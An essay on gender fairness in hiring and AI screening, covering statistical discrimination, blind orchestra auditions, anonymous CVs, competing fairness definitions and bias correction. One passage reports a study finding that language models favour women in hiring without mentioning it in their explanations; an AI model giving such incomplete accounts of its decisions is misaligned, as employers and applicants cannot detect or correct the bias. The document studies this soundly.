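The employers' beliefs may also be wrong. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that the standard models it surveys assume these beliefs are right. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals and found that only seven tested whether beliefs were accurate. They also proved that researchers can't identify the cause of discrimination from hiring decisions alone, because endless combinations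 of tastes and beliefs produce the same decisions. Adding data on performance doesn't solve the problem unless researchers assume employers' beliefs are correct.

In an online experiment, 589 people from the United States and India acted as workers and took a test of 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles and stated the most they would pay, in cents, to hire each worker. An employer who hired someone earned a cent for every question the worker had answered correctly, minus the wage. Afterwards the employers guessed each group's average score.

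| Gap | Wage offers (cents) | Actual scores | Employers' beliefs about scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | −1.05 | −3.32 | −1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |

Employers offered Indians more because they expected them to score higher, but the Indians scored slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that the employers were prejudiced against Americans. A model trained on their wage offers would have learned to predict higher wages for Indians, even though they didn't score higher.

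Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and had them judge ten more workers. The premium for Indians halved, but the penalty for women grew from about 1.1 cents to 1.7, because employers had underestimated how far women scored below men on this test. The increase is borderline significant in the simplest analysis and much clearer when each employer's judgements are compared before and after. Correcting a false belief can therefore increase discrimination as well as reduce it. Anyone who objects to statistical discrimination only because the beliefs behind it are often wrong would have to accept it when those beliefs are right.

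Outside the laboratory, such errors can last because an employer who rejects a good applicant seldom finds out, so nothing corrects the belief that led to the rejection. Employers can also easily judge applicants by the wrong average. Women who apply for engineering jobs may be more able, on average, than women in general, and an employer who hasn't noticed this will underestimate them. A model that learned from text about women in general could make the same mistake.

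Accuracy also doesn't settle what is fair to the individual. If the employer's beliefs are right and r is 0.6, the estimates for a man and a woman who would both perform at exactly 70 will average 66.0 and 64.4, so the woman is less likely to get an interview. The gap exists only because women in this example perform worse on average than men. The formula minimises errors across all applicants, but that doesn't show that it is fair to her. Bohren and colleagues themselves point out that an employer may sensibly give up some efficiency to pay two groups the same.

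So group averages may improve a prediction when they are accurate and the other evidence is poor. This is a reason to measure performance, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should act on the result, and it doesn't justify copying employers whose reasons nobody has checked.

### Whose values?

A developer who trains a model to ignore sex, or to favour women, sets a rule for employers who would otherwise decide for themselves. The developer may be a foreign company, and nobody elected its staff. One can conclude that the record of human decisions is the only neutral standard, and that a developer who dislikes it should try to persuade employers instead of overruling them.

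Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, supply the best premise for this argument, though they don't conclude that models should reproduce human judgements. They found a wide range of familiar human biases in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Societies disagree about which of these biases are prejudices, and they change their minds, so it may be impossible to write a fixed rule for removing them. For instance, the embeddings reproduced the greater stigma that people attach to mental illness than to physical illness. The paper asks whether that is a prejudice and who decides whether to correct it.

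The question is fair, but developers can't answer it from the human record, because there is no single record. Employers' behaviour varies between firms and may change over the decades, so a model that reproduces old callback patterns could revive a bias that employers have since dropped. People have also written a great deal about why hiring discrimination is wrong, and a developer who copies employers' behaviour but disregards those arguments is also making a value judgement.

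A model left alone wouldn't be neutral, since pretraining can exaggerate the patterns in human text, as it did in OLMo. To make a model reliably match employers' decisions, a developer would have to choose a set of callbacks and train on them. Caliskan and colleagues worry that a system that has stopped learning can keep an imperfect procedure in place long after people would have reconsidered it.

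The argument does succeed against a developer who changes the pattern of hiring without telling anyone. Employers and applicants should be able to find out which rule a model follows and object to it. But this applies just as much to a developer who chooses mirroring.

### Knowing about a bias and acting on it

Caliskan and colleagues offer a way to keep what is right in these arguments without building a biased screener. They describe an AI system as perception followed by action. In their data, how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs. A researcher trying to work out from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs that association, but using it to judge applicants does harm.

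For this reason they are sceptical of removing such associations from a model, because doing so gives it a false picture of the world and prejudice can still return through details that correlate with sex. They prefer a system that keeps the knowledge but controls its behaviour, just as people can know a stereotype and choose not to act on it. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan said that "we should treat biases as part of the language" and decide explicitly which ones are acceptable.

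In the accounting example, a model might have learned that male applicants average 60 and female applicants 56, while the decision rule uses the joint average of 58 for everyone. At a reliability of 0.6, both accountants get an estimate of 65.2. If the group averages are correct, the rule underrates the man by 0.8 points and overrates the woman by the same amount. Whoever adopts the rule accepts that loss of accuracy but doesn't have to pretend that the averages are equal.

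Once we separate predicting what employers would do from deciding whom to hire, only the argument from simulation gives a good reason to reproduce employers' bias, and it applies only to forecasts. When an economist simulates employers' decisions about fictional applicants, no real applicants are rejected.

Predicting managers' judgements and acting on them are hard to keep separate in practice. Suppose a software company forecasts which applicants a client's managers would call back, and the client interviews those with the highest forecasts. The managers' bias then affects who gets an interview, even if the company describes its product as pure prediction.

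Advice to jobseekers is a harder case. A woman who asks a job-search service about her chances in a mostly male occupation should get an honest answer, including any penalty she is likely to face. But if the service uses the same forecast to leave those jobs off her list of recommendations, it decides for her that she shouldn't apply.

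## The case for treating men and women alike

An employer can use forecasts of human bias and still want a screener without that bias. The simplest rule for such a screener is equal treatment, which means that changing only an applicant's gender should never change the decision.

One reason to treat men and women alike is that an accountant's sex has no bearing on whether the accounts are right, even if group averages can sometimes improve a guess about ability. Another is fairness to the individual, since a woman who is denied an interview because of what the employer believes about other women has no control over them.

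The rule also protects both sexes, whether a woman is applying to an engineering firm or a man to a nursery, and nobody has to work out first which of them is at a disadvantage. This matters for models because their bias can change direction from one version to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports such a change in racial bias and objects to both the old bias and the new one because a screener that favours one group "in either direction" fails a basic requirement.

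Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also argues for equal treatment. He counts it among the fundamental human rights that AI systems should uphold, and adds that an employer who ignores gender can draw on all the available talent.

### Three definitions of fairness

Write *x* for everything in an application except the applicant's gender, and *f* for the decision. Equal treatment requires, for every *x*:

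f(x, woman) = f(x, man)

If a model's answers vary from run to run, *f* is the probability that it invites the applicant. The equation must hold for each application, so an average gap of zero is not enough.

Other definitions of fairness compare groups of applicants instead of two versions of one application:

- Equal selection rates: the share of women invited equals the share of men invited.
- Equal selection rates among the qualified: the share of qualified women invited equals the share of qualified men invited.

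These definitions can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for accounting jobs, and the employer knows only whether each has an unbroken work record. For both sexes, 80% of applicants with an unbroken record are qualified, compared with 20% of those with a gap. Fifty men but only 25 women have an unbroken record, because more women took time out to look after children. So 50 men (40 + 10) and 35 women (20 + 15) are qualified.

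The employer first invites everyone with an unbroken record and nobody else. It then adds women with gaps, chosen at random: 25 to equalise selection rates, or 40 to equalise rates among the qualified. The table gives the average results.

| Rule | Men invited | Women invited | Qualified men invited | Qualified women invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
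| Equal selection rates | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Equal rates among the qualified | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |

Each of the three rules satisfies only its own definition. Under equal treatment, women get half as many invitations as men, and a qualified woman is less likely to be invited than a qualified man. Inviting women with gaps as well can fix either problem, but not both at once, and it means a woman with a gap may be invited when a man with the same record would not be.

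If the employer invites the same share of qualified women as of qualified men, an invitation also becomes weaker evidence that a woman is qualified than that a man is. Under equal treatment, 80% of the invited applicants of each sex are qualified. When the employer equalises the rates, the figure is still 80% for men but only 43% for women (28 of 65). *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites a general result of this kind. If two groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, no imperfect screener can equalise both the share of unqualified people it selects and the share of its selections who are qualified.

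Part of the conflict comes from poor evidence. If a work test identified qualified applicants perfectly, the employer could invite exactly those 50 men and 35 women without considering sex. This would satisfy both equal treatment and equal rates among the qualified. Overall selection rates would still be 50% for men and 35% for women, and no test can close that gap, because it comes from a difference in qualifications.

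### Orchestras and their screens

One way to make human recruiters treat men and women alike is to hide each candidate's sex. Most leading American orchestras began doing this in the 1970s and 1980s by putting musicians behind a screen for at least the first round of an audition. Some also laid a carpet so that the jury would not recognise a woman's footsteps. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes, and then walk with her so that the jury heard his footsteps instead.

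In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) examined the audition records of 7,065 musicians at eight orchestras. Women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's when every round was blind, meaning that musicians played behind a screen, and 0.6 points above men's otherwise. Blind auditions may have attracted weaker female players, so Goldin and Rouse also compared the same musicians with and without a screen.

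In preliminary rounds of orchestra auditions that led straight to a final, women advanced 28.6% of the time behind a screen and 19.3% of the time in view of the jury. Men advanced 20.2% and 22.5% of the time, respectively. The women's rate was nearly 50% higher with a screen, which is presumably the source of the famous claim that screens improved women's chances by 50%. Goldin and Rouse also reported that a screen made a woman several times as likely to win a final, but this rests on very few cases. The women in this comparison won about four of their 17 finals behind a screen and two of their 23 without one.

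In the semifinals, by contrast, women advanced 38.5% of the time behind a screen and 56.8% without one. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who could see the players were deliberately helping women at that stage. Over the whole process, they estimated that blind auditions raised a woman's chance of being hired by about one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. One point would be a large gain for candidates whose chance was below 3%, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

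Goldin and Rouse's study became a standard argument for hiding applicants' identities, but statisticians later criticized it. In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Jonatan Pallesen points out that its main table contains at least eight tests and that only one result falls below the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.042 that rises to about 0.33 after correcting for the number of tests. According to The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*, Andrew Gelman of Columbia University concluded that "the data are too noisy to form any strong conclusions" and couldn't work out how Goldin and Rouse had arrived at 50%.

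According to the columnist Faye Flam in The Japan Times (2019), Goldin replied that the number comes from musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen, which fits the calculation above. Flam adds, correctly, that noisy data don't prove that screens had no effect, but the study still can't establish that screens got more women hired. Goldin and Rouse had warned that some estimates were not statistically significant and that the semifinal results contradicted the rest.

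A newer study gives a better reason to believe that seeing the player affects a jury's decision. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) used records from 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They looked at 1,339 performances in later rounds, including only rounds whose candidates had been selected blind, so that an earlier jury's bias would not distort the comparison. They asked whether the effect of a screen depended on how many women play the instrument in French orchestras.

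The screen's effect depended on how many of an instrument's players were women. For an instrument with 10% female players, the estimates imply that a woman's odds of passing a round were about 1.5 times a man's behind a screen, but only about half of his when the jury could see them. For an instrument with 75% female players, a woman's odds were a little over half of a man's behind a screen and about twice his without it. Where the sexes were evenly balanced, the screen made little difference. A screen would therefore help players whose sex was in the minority on their instrument, such as female trombonists and male flautists.

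Musicians whose sex was less common for their instrument did better when the jury could not see them. Parodi and colleagues think this is because only the most able and determined had persisted with an "atypical" instrument. If so, juries who preferred male trombonists were favoring the weaker group. The orchestras did not assign screens at random, so other differences between blind and open rounds could explain some of the result. Still, the pattern closely resembles the gender gradient in callbacks, and it comes from juries making real decisions.

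### Applications without names

In an Australian experiment, hiding applicants' gender reduced the number of women shortlisted. Women made up 59.0% of the country's public service in 2016 but only 42.9% of its senior executives, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the government wanted to know whether biased shortlisting contributed. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, had more than 2,100 public servants shortlist applicants for an imaginary senior post. Some, chosen at random, saw the applicants' names, and the rest saw the same applications without them. Those who saw names were about 3% more likely to shortlist a woman and about 3% less likely to shortlist a man than those who did not.

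Someone who believes in equal treatment would call this result a success, because removing the names stopped them from affecting decisions, even if it disappoints anyone who hoped that anonymity would bring more women into senior posts. However, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet stresses that the recruitment was hypothetical and that bias could also enter through advertisements, interviews and the choice of panel.

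*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, reports a similarly surprising result about ethnic background from a French trial with real vacancies. The public employment service invited firms to take part, then randomly assigned them to receive either ordinary or anonymous CVs. Immigrants, their children and residents of deprived neighbourhoods were less likely to get an interview when their CVs were anonymous.

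This is partly because firms could refuse to take part, so those that agreed were probably friendlier to minority applicants than the average firm. The researchers also argue that recruiters made allowances when they could see a name. Recruiters might treat a patchy work history as a sign of few opportunities if they knew the applicant came from a minority, and as a sign of low ability if they didn't know.

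Neither trial shows that anonymity generally harms the groups it is supposed to help. Hiding a trait removes any effect it had, so the result depends on which group recruiters favored beforehand. Flam reports that after the managers of the Hubble Space Telescope removed names from proposals for observing time, women had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years of records.

### Clues in the rest of the application

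An applicant's sex is harder to hide on a CV than in a blind orchestra audition, where a carpet can muffle footsteps. Even without a name, a career gap, a netball team or a degree from a women's college can reveal it. Rozado raises the possibility that men and women also describe the same work differently in real CVs, though language models wrote the CVs in his own experiment.

This is a problem for the formal definition. A screener that receives no gender field automatically satisfies f(x, woman) = f(x, man), even if it marks down every mention of netball, because its decision depends only on *x*.

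The usual reply is that job relevance should decide what counts as part of *x*. Captaining a women's chess club and captaining a men's one are evidence of the same abilities, so a fair test should swap the clubs along with the names. An employer can also compare results for men and women after removing the obvious clues, as Rozado recommends in his Manhattan Institute report. A difference would show the employer where to look for unequal treatment, but it wouldn't prove it, because the applicants may differ in relevant ways. Experiments on hiding names from models address how well this works when a language model does the screening.

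Some clues to an applicant's sex have no equivalent for the other sex. If a woman's CV mentions a year of maternity leave, it isn't obvious what the otherwise identical man did that year. He might have taken parental leave, been ill or travelled, and an employer could reasonably view each differently. Even though the equation is exact, somebody has to judge which two applications count as the same before applying it.

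A career gap is a harder case because it can both reveal an applicant's sex and affect their work. Software skills, for example, may fade over five years away. An employer could check, separately for men and women, whether people with gaps perform worse once hired. If they do, the gap is relevant to the job and the employer may count it against everyone. Otherwise, the employer has no good reason to use it.

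### Unequal records

Even a relevant criterion can pass on an earlier disadvantage. In the applicant pool above, fewer women had unbroken records because women had done more of the childcare, so under equal treatment they received half as many invitations. Each woman got the same decision as a man with her record would have, but the men and women had not had the same chance to build that record. An employer who looks only at the CV may reward people for an easier path.

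Defenders of equal treatment can reply that equal treatment requires the same criteria for everyone but allows the employer to change them. The employer in the example could stop requiring an unbroken record and give every applicant with a gap a work test. A perfect test would find 15 more qualified women. It would also find ten more qualified men, whom every rule in the table leaves out.

The allowances that French recruiters apparently made for minority applicants suggest another remedy. An employer can ask every applicant to explain gaps and setbacks, which puts the explanation into *x*. The employer can then consider the reasons of both a woman who looked after a child and a man who looked after a parent. Without these explanations, a recruiter may assume that a woman's gap is innocent and a man's is not, or may suspect every woman with a gap of planning another one.

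Better criteria can't remove the whole objection. The example still has 50 qualified men and 35 qualified women. If discrimination at school or in earlier jobs caused that difference, equal treatment in hiring leaves it in place. Someone who accepts the rule has to rely on training, childcare or wider advertising to change who is qualified and who applies. The main disagreement with supporters of correction is over whether that is enough or the employer should favour women directly.

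### Is hiring a task where group differences should count?

A broader objection to equal treatment is that ignoring group differences can make a model wrong or unjust. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by treating all groups the same. Yet the American draft applies only to men, and a model that denies this is mistaken. Equal treatment can also be unjust, as when a shop bans its employees from wearing any headwear, including hijabs. American law generally requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious dress.

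Wang, Phan and their co-workers wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. They scored ten models on two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on the first measure, difference awareness, while one that always distinguishes may score well on it but will do badly on the second. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had the best results on established fairness tests, at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation answered that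 neither sex was. These models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

Parts of hiring do require difference awareness. A model needs it to advise an employer on religious dress, or to advise a synagogue, which may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. American law also lets employers consider sex in the rare jobs where it is a genuine requirement. A model asked which occupations have few women should give the true figures.

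When two accountants have the same CV, their sex doesn't alter what the job requires, and neither needs an accommodation. Wang, Phan and colleagues say that a group-blind model passes tests involving a choice between otherwise equal candidates, and they don't argue that it should fail them. They do include questions on affirmative action, where the right answer can be that an occupation needs "a greater effort" to increase the representation of Black Americans. But an employer could make that effort by advertising more widely or paying for training, and still apply one standard to every applicant.

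Their results also give a practical reason to keep the screening rule simple. When they prompted models to pay more attention to group differences, the models got better at noticing differences that mattered but also drew more distinctions where they shouldn't have. An employer who asks a screener to consider gender only when appropriate is relying on judgement these models lacked. If the instruction is never to let gender change the decision, the employer can at least test for violations by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's gender.

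## The case for correcting past discrimination

An employer whose decisions stay the same when only the applicant's gender is changed could still undervalue women, because the rest of the record may reflect past discrimination. If earlier managers rated women lower than they deserved, a woman with the same record as a man is probably the better candidate, and treating them alike repeats the managers' mistake.

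Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain, whose managers rated them on performance and potential. Women got higher ratings than men for performance but lower ones for potential. Their potential ratings were 8.3% lower on average, and they were 14% less likely to be promoted, according to Somers's summary of the research for MIT's business school. The potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the promotion gap, but they underestimated women, who went on to outperform men with the same rating. A screener that used these ratings and ignored sex would treat a man and a woman as equals when the woman was likely to perform better, so even an employer who cares only about performance has a reason to correct the ratings.

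A program can also learn to make worse decisions from biased records. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness rule can then make the program more accurate. In an invented example, 70 of every 100 people with strong CVs do well in a job, as do 30 of every 100 with weak CVs, regardless of sex. Managers record the men's results correctly but mark 30% of the successful women as failures. Only 49 of every 100 women with strong CVs are then recorded as successes, so a program that fits a separate rule for each sex will match the records best by accepting men with strong CVs and rejecting all women.

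If the program must accept the same share of each sex's recorded successes, it can't reject every woman without also rejecting every man. That would cause far too many errors if most of the data concern men. Its best option is to accept strong CVs from both sexes, which is also the most accurate rule in reality.

The proof assumes that men and women are equally likely to succeed and that the records aren't too badly distorted. In the example, a strong CV predicts success equally well for both sexes, so the developer could more simply learn the rule from the men's records and apply it to everyone. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this would remove the problem, and it would also treat men and women the same. Correcting by sex improves on this only when the same record means different things for men and women, as the potential ratings did.

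### Two assumptions about data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate what a decision-maker wants to know from what it can observe. An employer may want to know how well an applicant understands the job, for example, but see only their years of experience. Any claim that a decision is fair therefore depends on an assumption about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

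- "What you see is what you get": the data show people roughly as they are. For any two applicants, the recorded difference is within some small amount of the real one.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of real ability, so a large gap between their records must come from distortion.

If the data describe people accurately, it is fair to treat applicants with similar records similarly, and equalizing results for men and women is unfair to those with better records. But if the groups are equal and the data are distorted, relying on the records carries that distortion into hiring decisions, and equalizing results avoids discrimination. Friedler and colleagues conclude that no single method is right under both assumptions.

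Both assumptions could also be wrong, because a real difference may be smaller than the records suggest. Equalising the results would then be unfair to the stronger group, while relying on the records would be unfair to the other. The employer needs to know how much of the gap is real, but it usually can't find out directly because, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out, the underlying quality is typically unmeasurable. Even if men and women in general are equally able, the men and women who apply for a particular job may not be.

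"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim that the employer should treat the groups as equal even though they differ, because the difference comes from circumstances beyond the applicants' control. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but the consequences differ. If managers underrated a good engineer, correcting the rating gets the employer a better engineer. But if an applicant never learned the necessary mathematics because her school was bad, she still won't know it when the employer ignores the difference.

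### Preserving and transforming bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* sorts measures of fairness by how they treat bias already in the data. A measure is "bias preserving" if a program that reproduced past decisions perfectly would always satisfy it. Otherwise it is "bias transforming", and whoever uses it has to decide which biases the system should have.

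Suppose an employer defines "qualified" as "hired in the past". Requiring equal selection rates among the qualified is then bias preserving, because a model that perfectly copies the old decisions selects every qualified man and every qualified woman, however few women the firm used to hire. Requiring equal selection rates overall is bias transforming, because the same model would fail that test if the firm had hired men at a higher rate than women. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 measures listed in a 2018 review as bias preserving.

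Equal treatment doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model that perfectly copies past hiring decisions meets this standard only if someone could predict those decisions without knowing the applicants' sex. If managers rejected women whose CVs matched those of men they hired, the model fails the standard. Equal treatment would remove that bias but leave in place any bias that had already shaped the CVs.

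Knowing whether a measure is labelled bias-preserving or bias-transforming isn't enough to decide whether to use it. Blum and Stangl's fairness rule is listed as bias-preserving, yet in their model it undoes the managers' bias, because the program can't identify the women the managers misjudged and so can't copy the mistakes exactly. A bias-transforming measure can do harm. Wachter and colleagues, who generally prefer such measures, give the example of a bank that equalises loan approvals between groups with unequal incomes and drives more people in the poorer group into bankruptcy.

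### Three forms of correction

People who favour correction may want to repair a biased measurement, break ties between equal candidates, or prefer candidates from a group in order to change its representation. An argument for one of these often doesn't support the others.

Repairing a measurement means changing how the employer reads the evidence. This assumes that members of one group find it harder to get a given score, as *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) puts it. The justification is accuracy, so the employer needs evidence showing that the measure is wrong and by how much. The retail chain could have stopped using potential ratings, or raised women's ratings by the average shortfall. Raising them is a kind of statistical discrimination, because it judges each woman partly by an average for women and overrates those whose managers were fair. Replacing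 the rating with a better measure avoids this, and should come first where possible.

Breaking ties means choosing the woman, or the man, only when two candidates are equally good. The employer loses no quality, but it still has to explain why it doesn't choose at random. The effect depends on how finely it scores people. If a model rates applicants from 1 to 5, many will tie, and a rule that sounds modest could decide who gets most of the interviews. A tie-breaking rule is also easy to mistake for a strong preference. In a test where a model chooses between an identical Mr. X and Ms. X, every case is a tie, so a model that broke ties in women's favour would always pick Ms. X. Giving Mr. X a slightly better record would reveal the difference, because a model that only broke ties would then pick him.

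Favoring a group to increase its representation sometimes means choosing a candidate who looks weaker on the evidence. Accuracy can't justify that choice, so the case has to rest on compensation or on the preference's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* traces both arguments to 1973, when Judith Jarvis Thomson defended job preferences as redress for past exclusion and Thomas Nagel defended them for the social good they might do. *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny* (Anderson, 2002) favors a forward-looking argument, that integrating institutions removes barriers that still hold people back. Anderson wrote about race, and the argument applies to gender only to the extent that a lack of women in an occupation keeps other women out.

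In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) explains why correcting inaccurate data isn't always enough. Injustice can make data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate good employees, but it can also harm people in ways that the data accurately reflect. In one example, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because her school was unfairly underfunded. An employer who rejects her for that reason compounds the injustice, and Hellman argues that this counts against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it. The argument supports helping people like Aliyah, but it doesn't justify a preference for all women, many of whom went to excellent schools.

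### A uniform preference on the gender gradient

The simplest correction is to favour women by the same amount in every occupation. For example, a developer could take a model that reproduces the human pattern estimated from the field experiments and add three percentage points to women's callback rate in each one.

| Women's share of the occupation | Human gap (points) | Gap with 3 points added | Change needed for a zero gap |
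|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.02 | −0.02 | 3.02 towards women |
| 20% | −1.39 | +1.61 | 1.39 towards women |
| 50% | +1.06 | +4.06 | 1.06 towards men |
| 90% | +4.32 | +7.32 | 4.32 towards men |
| 100% | +5.13 | +8.13 | 5.13 towards men |

The preference almost exactly removes the bias in an occupation with no women. Everywhere else it overshoots or adds to a bias that already favoured women. The gender gradient stays at 8.15, because moving every point on a line up by three doesn't change its slope.

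The uniform preference would disadvantage men most in jobs such as nursing and childcare. If women hold 90% of the jobs and employers call back 20% of male applicants, a man already has to send about 122 applications to get as many callbacks as a woman gets from 100. The preference would raise that number to about 137.

A correction aimed at segregation would do the opposite, favouring women in engineering and men in nursing. To change the mix of people in those jobs, and not merely stop employers reinforcing it, the preference would have to be larger than the last column of the table shows. Galos and Coppock note that if such efforts prevailed everywhere, the gradient would be negative. In practice, most efforts have tried to bring women into male-dominated fields, which Galos and Coppock think is often appropriate. Male-dominated occupations tend to pay more, and men who enter female-dominated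 ones don't seem to earn less than the women there.

Someone who wants to reduce the pay gap can consistently help women into engineering without helping men into nursing, but someone who objects to the segregation of jobs by sex in itself cannot. Neither aim supports favoring women who apply to be nurses, and a man turned away from a nursery job gains nothing from the high salaries of male engineers.

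### Objections to correction

Critics of preferential hiring say that it burdens the wrong people. In the 1970s, Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman argued that it helps well-educated women and African Americans, whom past discrimination has probably harmed least, and disadvantages young white men, who are least likely to be responsible for that discrimination. Mary Anne Warren replied that a man who loses a job this way has probably gained from sexism elsewhere, and that a woman who gets one has probably suffered from it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a preference meant to offset these effects would have to fit each applicant's background, which a blanket preference doesn't do. Warren's argument from probability may be good enough for judging a policy, but it won't satisfy a man who hasn't gained from sexism.

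The objection is much weaker against correcting biased ratings. A man who ranked first only because managers underrated a woman had no claim to the place.

Another objection is that nobody knows how large the past bias was, and too large a correction creates a new bias. Benson and colleagues studied one retail chain, and the field experiments leave open whether employers in male-dominated jobs still favour men at all. Supporters can answer that making no correction also relies on an estimate, that the bias was zero, and that an employer can improve its estimate over time. The correction is too small if women who only just qualify go on to outperform men who only just qualify, and too large if they do worse. This check needs a fair measure of performance and gives no information about rejected applicants. Wachter and colleagues point out that learning about them would often require giving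 some applicants positive decisions at random.

Several people may also correct for the same bias without knowing that the others are doing so. A developer could train a model to favour women, the employer could add its own preference, and a recruiter could choose women from the shortlist to meet a target. Each step might be reasonable alone, but together they could overcorrect. Many models already favour women on average, so an employer should measure the whole process for each occupation before adding a correction.

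Another question is who has the authority to choose. An employer that finds a fault in its own ratings knows where the error came from and can take responsibility for the remedy, but a developer's correction reaches every customer at once, including firms that never favoured men. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers and can in principle be tackled firm by firm, whereas the patterns they measured appeared in models from every vendor they tested.

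A developer that leaves the data alone is also making a choice for every customer. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose publishing the choice with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute it. That seems right, but it favours leaving the decision to the employer, who knows the job and the applicants, and having the developer supply a model that doesn't already lean one way.

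### A chosen correction and an unplanned lean

A correction, in the sense defended here, is deliberate. Someone has identified a bias, estimated its size, decided whom to favour and by how much, and told the people affected. They can also say what evidence would make them stop. A model that favours women without anyone having taken these steps is not a correction in this sense.

The preferences researchers have found in models don't look like an attempt to correct human discrimination. Developers attempting that would presumably have started with disabled applicants, who receive 41% fewer positive responses from human employers than other applicants. Yet Wang and colleagues found that post-training more than doubled models' penalty against disabled candidates while increasing their preference for women. They trace this partly to the training data, at least for OLMo 3, the only model family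 in the study with fully open data. In that data, examples promoting equality for disabled people were 34% less common than examples promoting gender equality.

The pattern across occupations doesn't suggest that the preference was planned either. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 3 assume more often that a worker was a woman, but the pretrained model's occupational stereotypes persisted. They studied writing, not hiring, but the result resembles the uniform preference for women, which raises their chances by a similar amount across occupations and leaves the differences between occupations in place.

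Models also don't reliably disclose the preference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention when they explain their decisions. It detected 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all in favour of women. Safety training meant to prevent harm to marginalised groups may overcorrect, but the study didn't test this hypothesis. The hiring task also covered only software engineering, where a supporter of correction might welcome the result. The same bias in a model that screens nurses would add to the bias men already face in nursing, and the employer might never learn of it from the model's explanations.

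## The case for keeping models out of the decision

Mirroring, equal treatment and correction all require someone to choose a rule for the model and check that the model follows it. People who want models kept out of hiring decisions doubt that anyone can do this. A general-purpose model wasn't built for hiring, and its developer can change it at any time. Name-swapping tests can miss a bias, the model's own explanations may not reveal it, and a developer has no obvious authority to choose a rule for every employer. They conclude that no choice of bias is acceptable, so a model shouldn't rank or reject applicants.

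Keeping models out of the decision could mean several policies. A full ban would bar employers from using models anywhere in recruitment. Bias alone hardly justifies that, since a program that schedules interviews doesn't select anyone. A narrower rule would allow clerical help, such as checking whether an applicant for a nursing job lists a nursing licence. A person can easily verify that answer, unlike a ranking of applicants for an accounting job. Summaries are a borderline case, because a recruiter who reads one instead of the full application sees only what the model kept. The loosest rule would let the model recommend candidates as long as a person decides. Whether that keeps the model out of the decision depends on how people respond to its advice.

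### One system, many employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. A good applicant who applies to all ten gets three wrongful rejections on average, whether or not the employers share a model. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject that applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is 30%.

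Many human recruiters share the same stereotypes, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. But Kline, Rose and Walters found that gender gaps differ even between firms in the same industry, so a woman whom one firm undervalues may do better at another. If both firms used the same model, she would face the same bias at each.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, looked for repeated rejection in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. Its system is not a language model. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a program to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The program then marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

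The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the programs did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers couldn't see employers' final decisions, but they count these applications as rejections because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and nobody could read them all.

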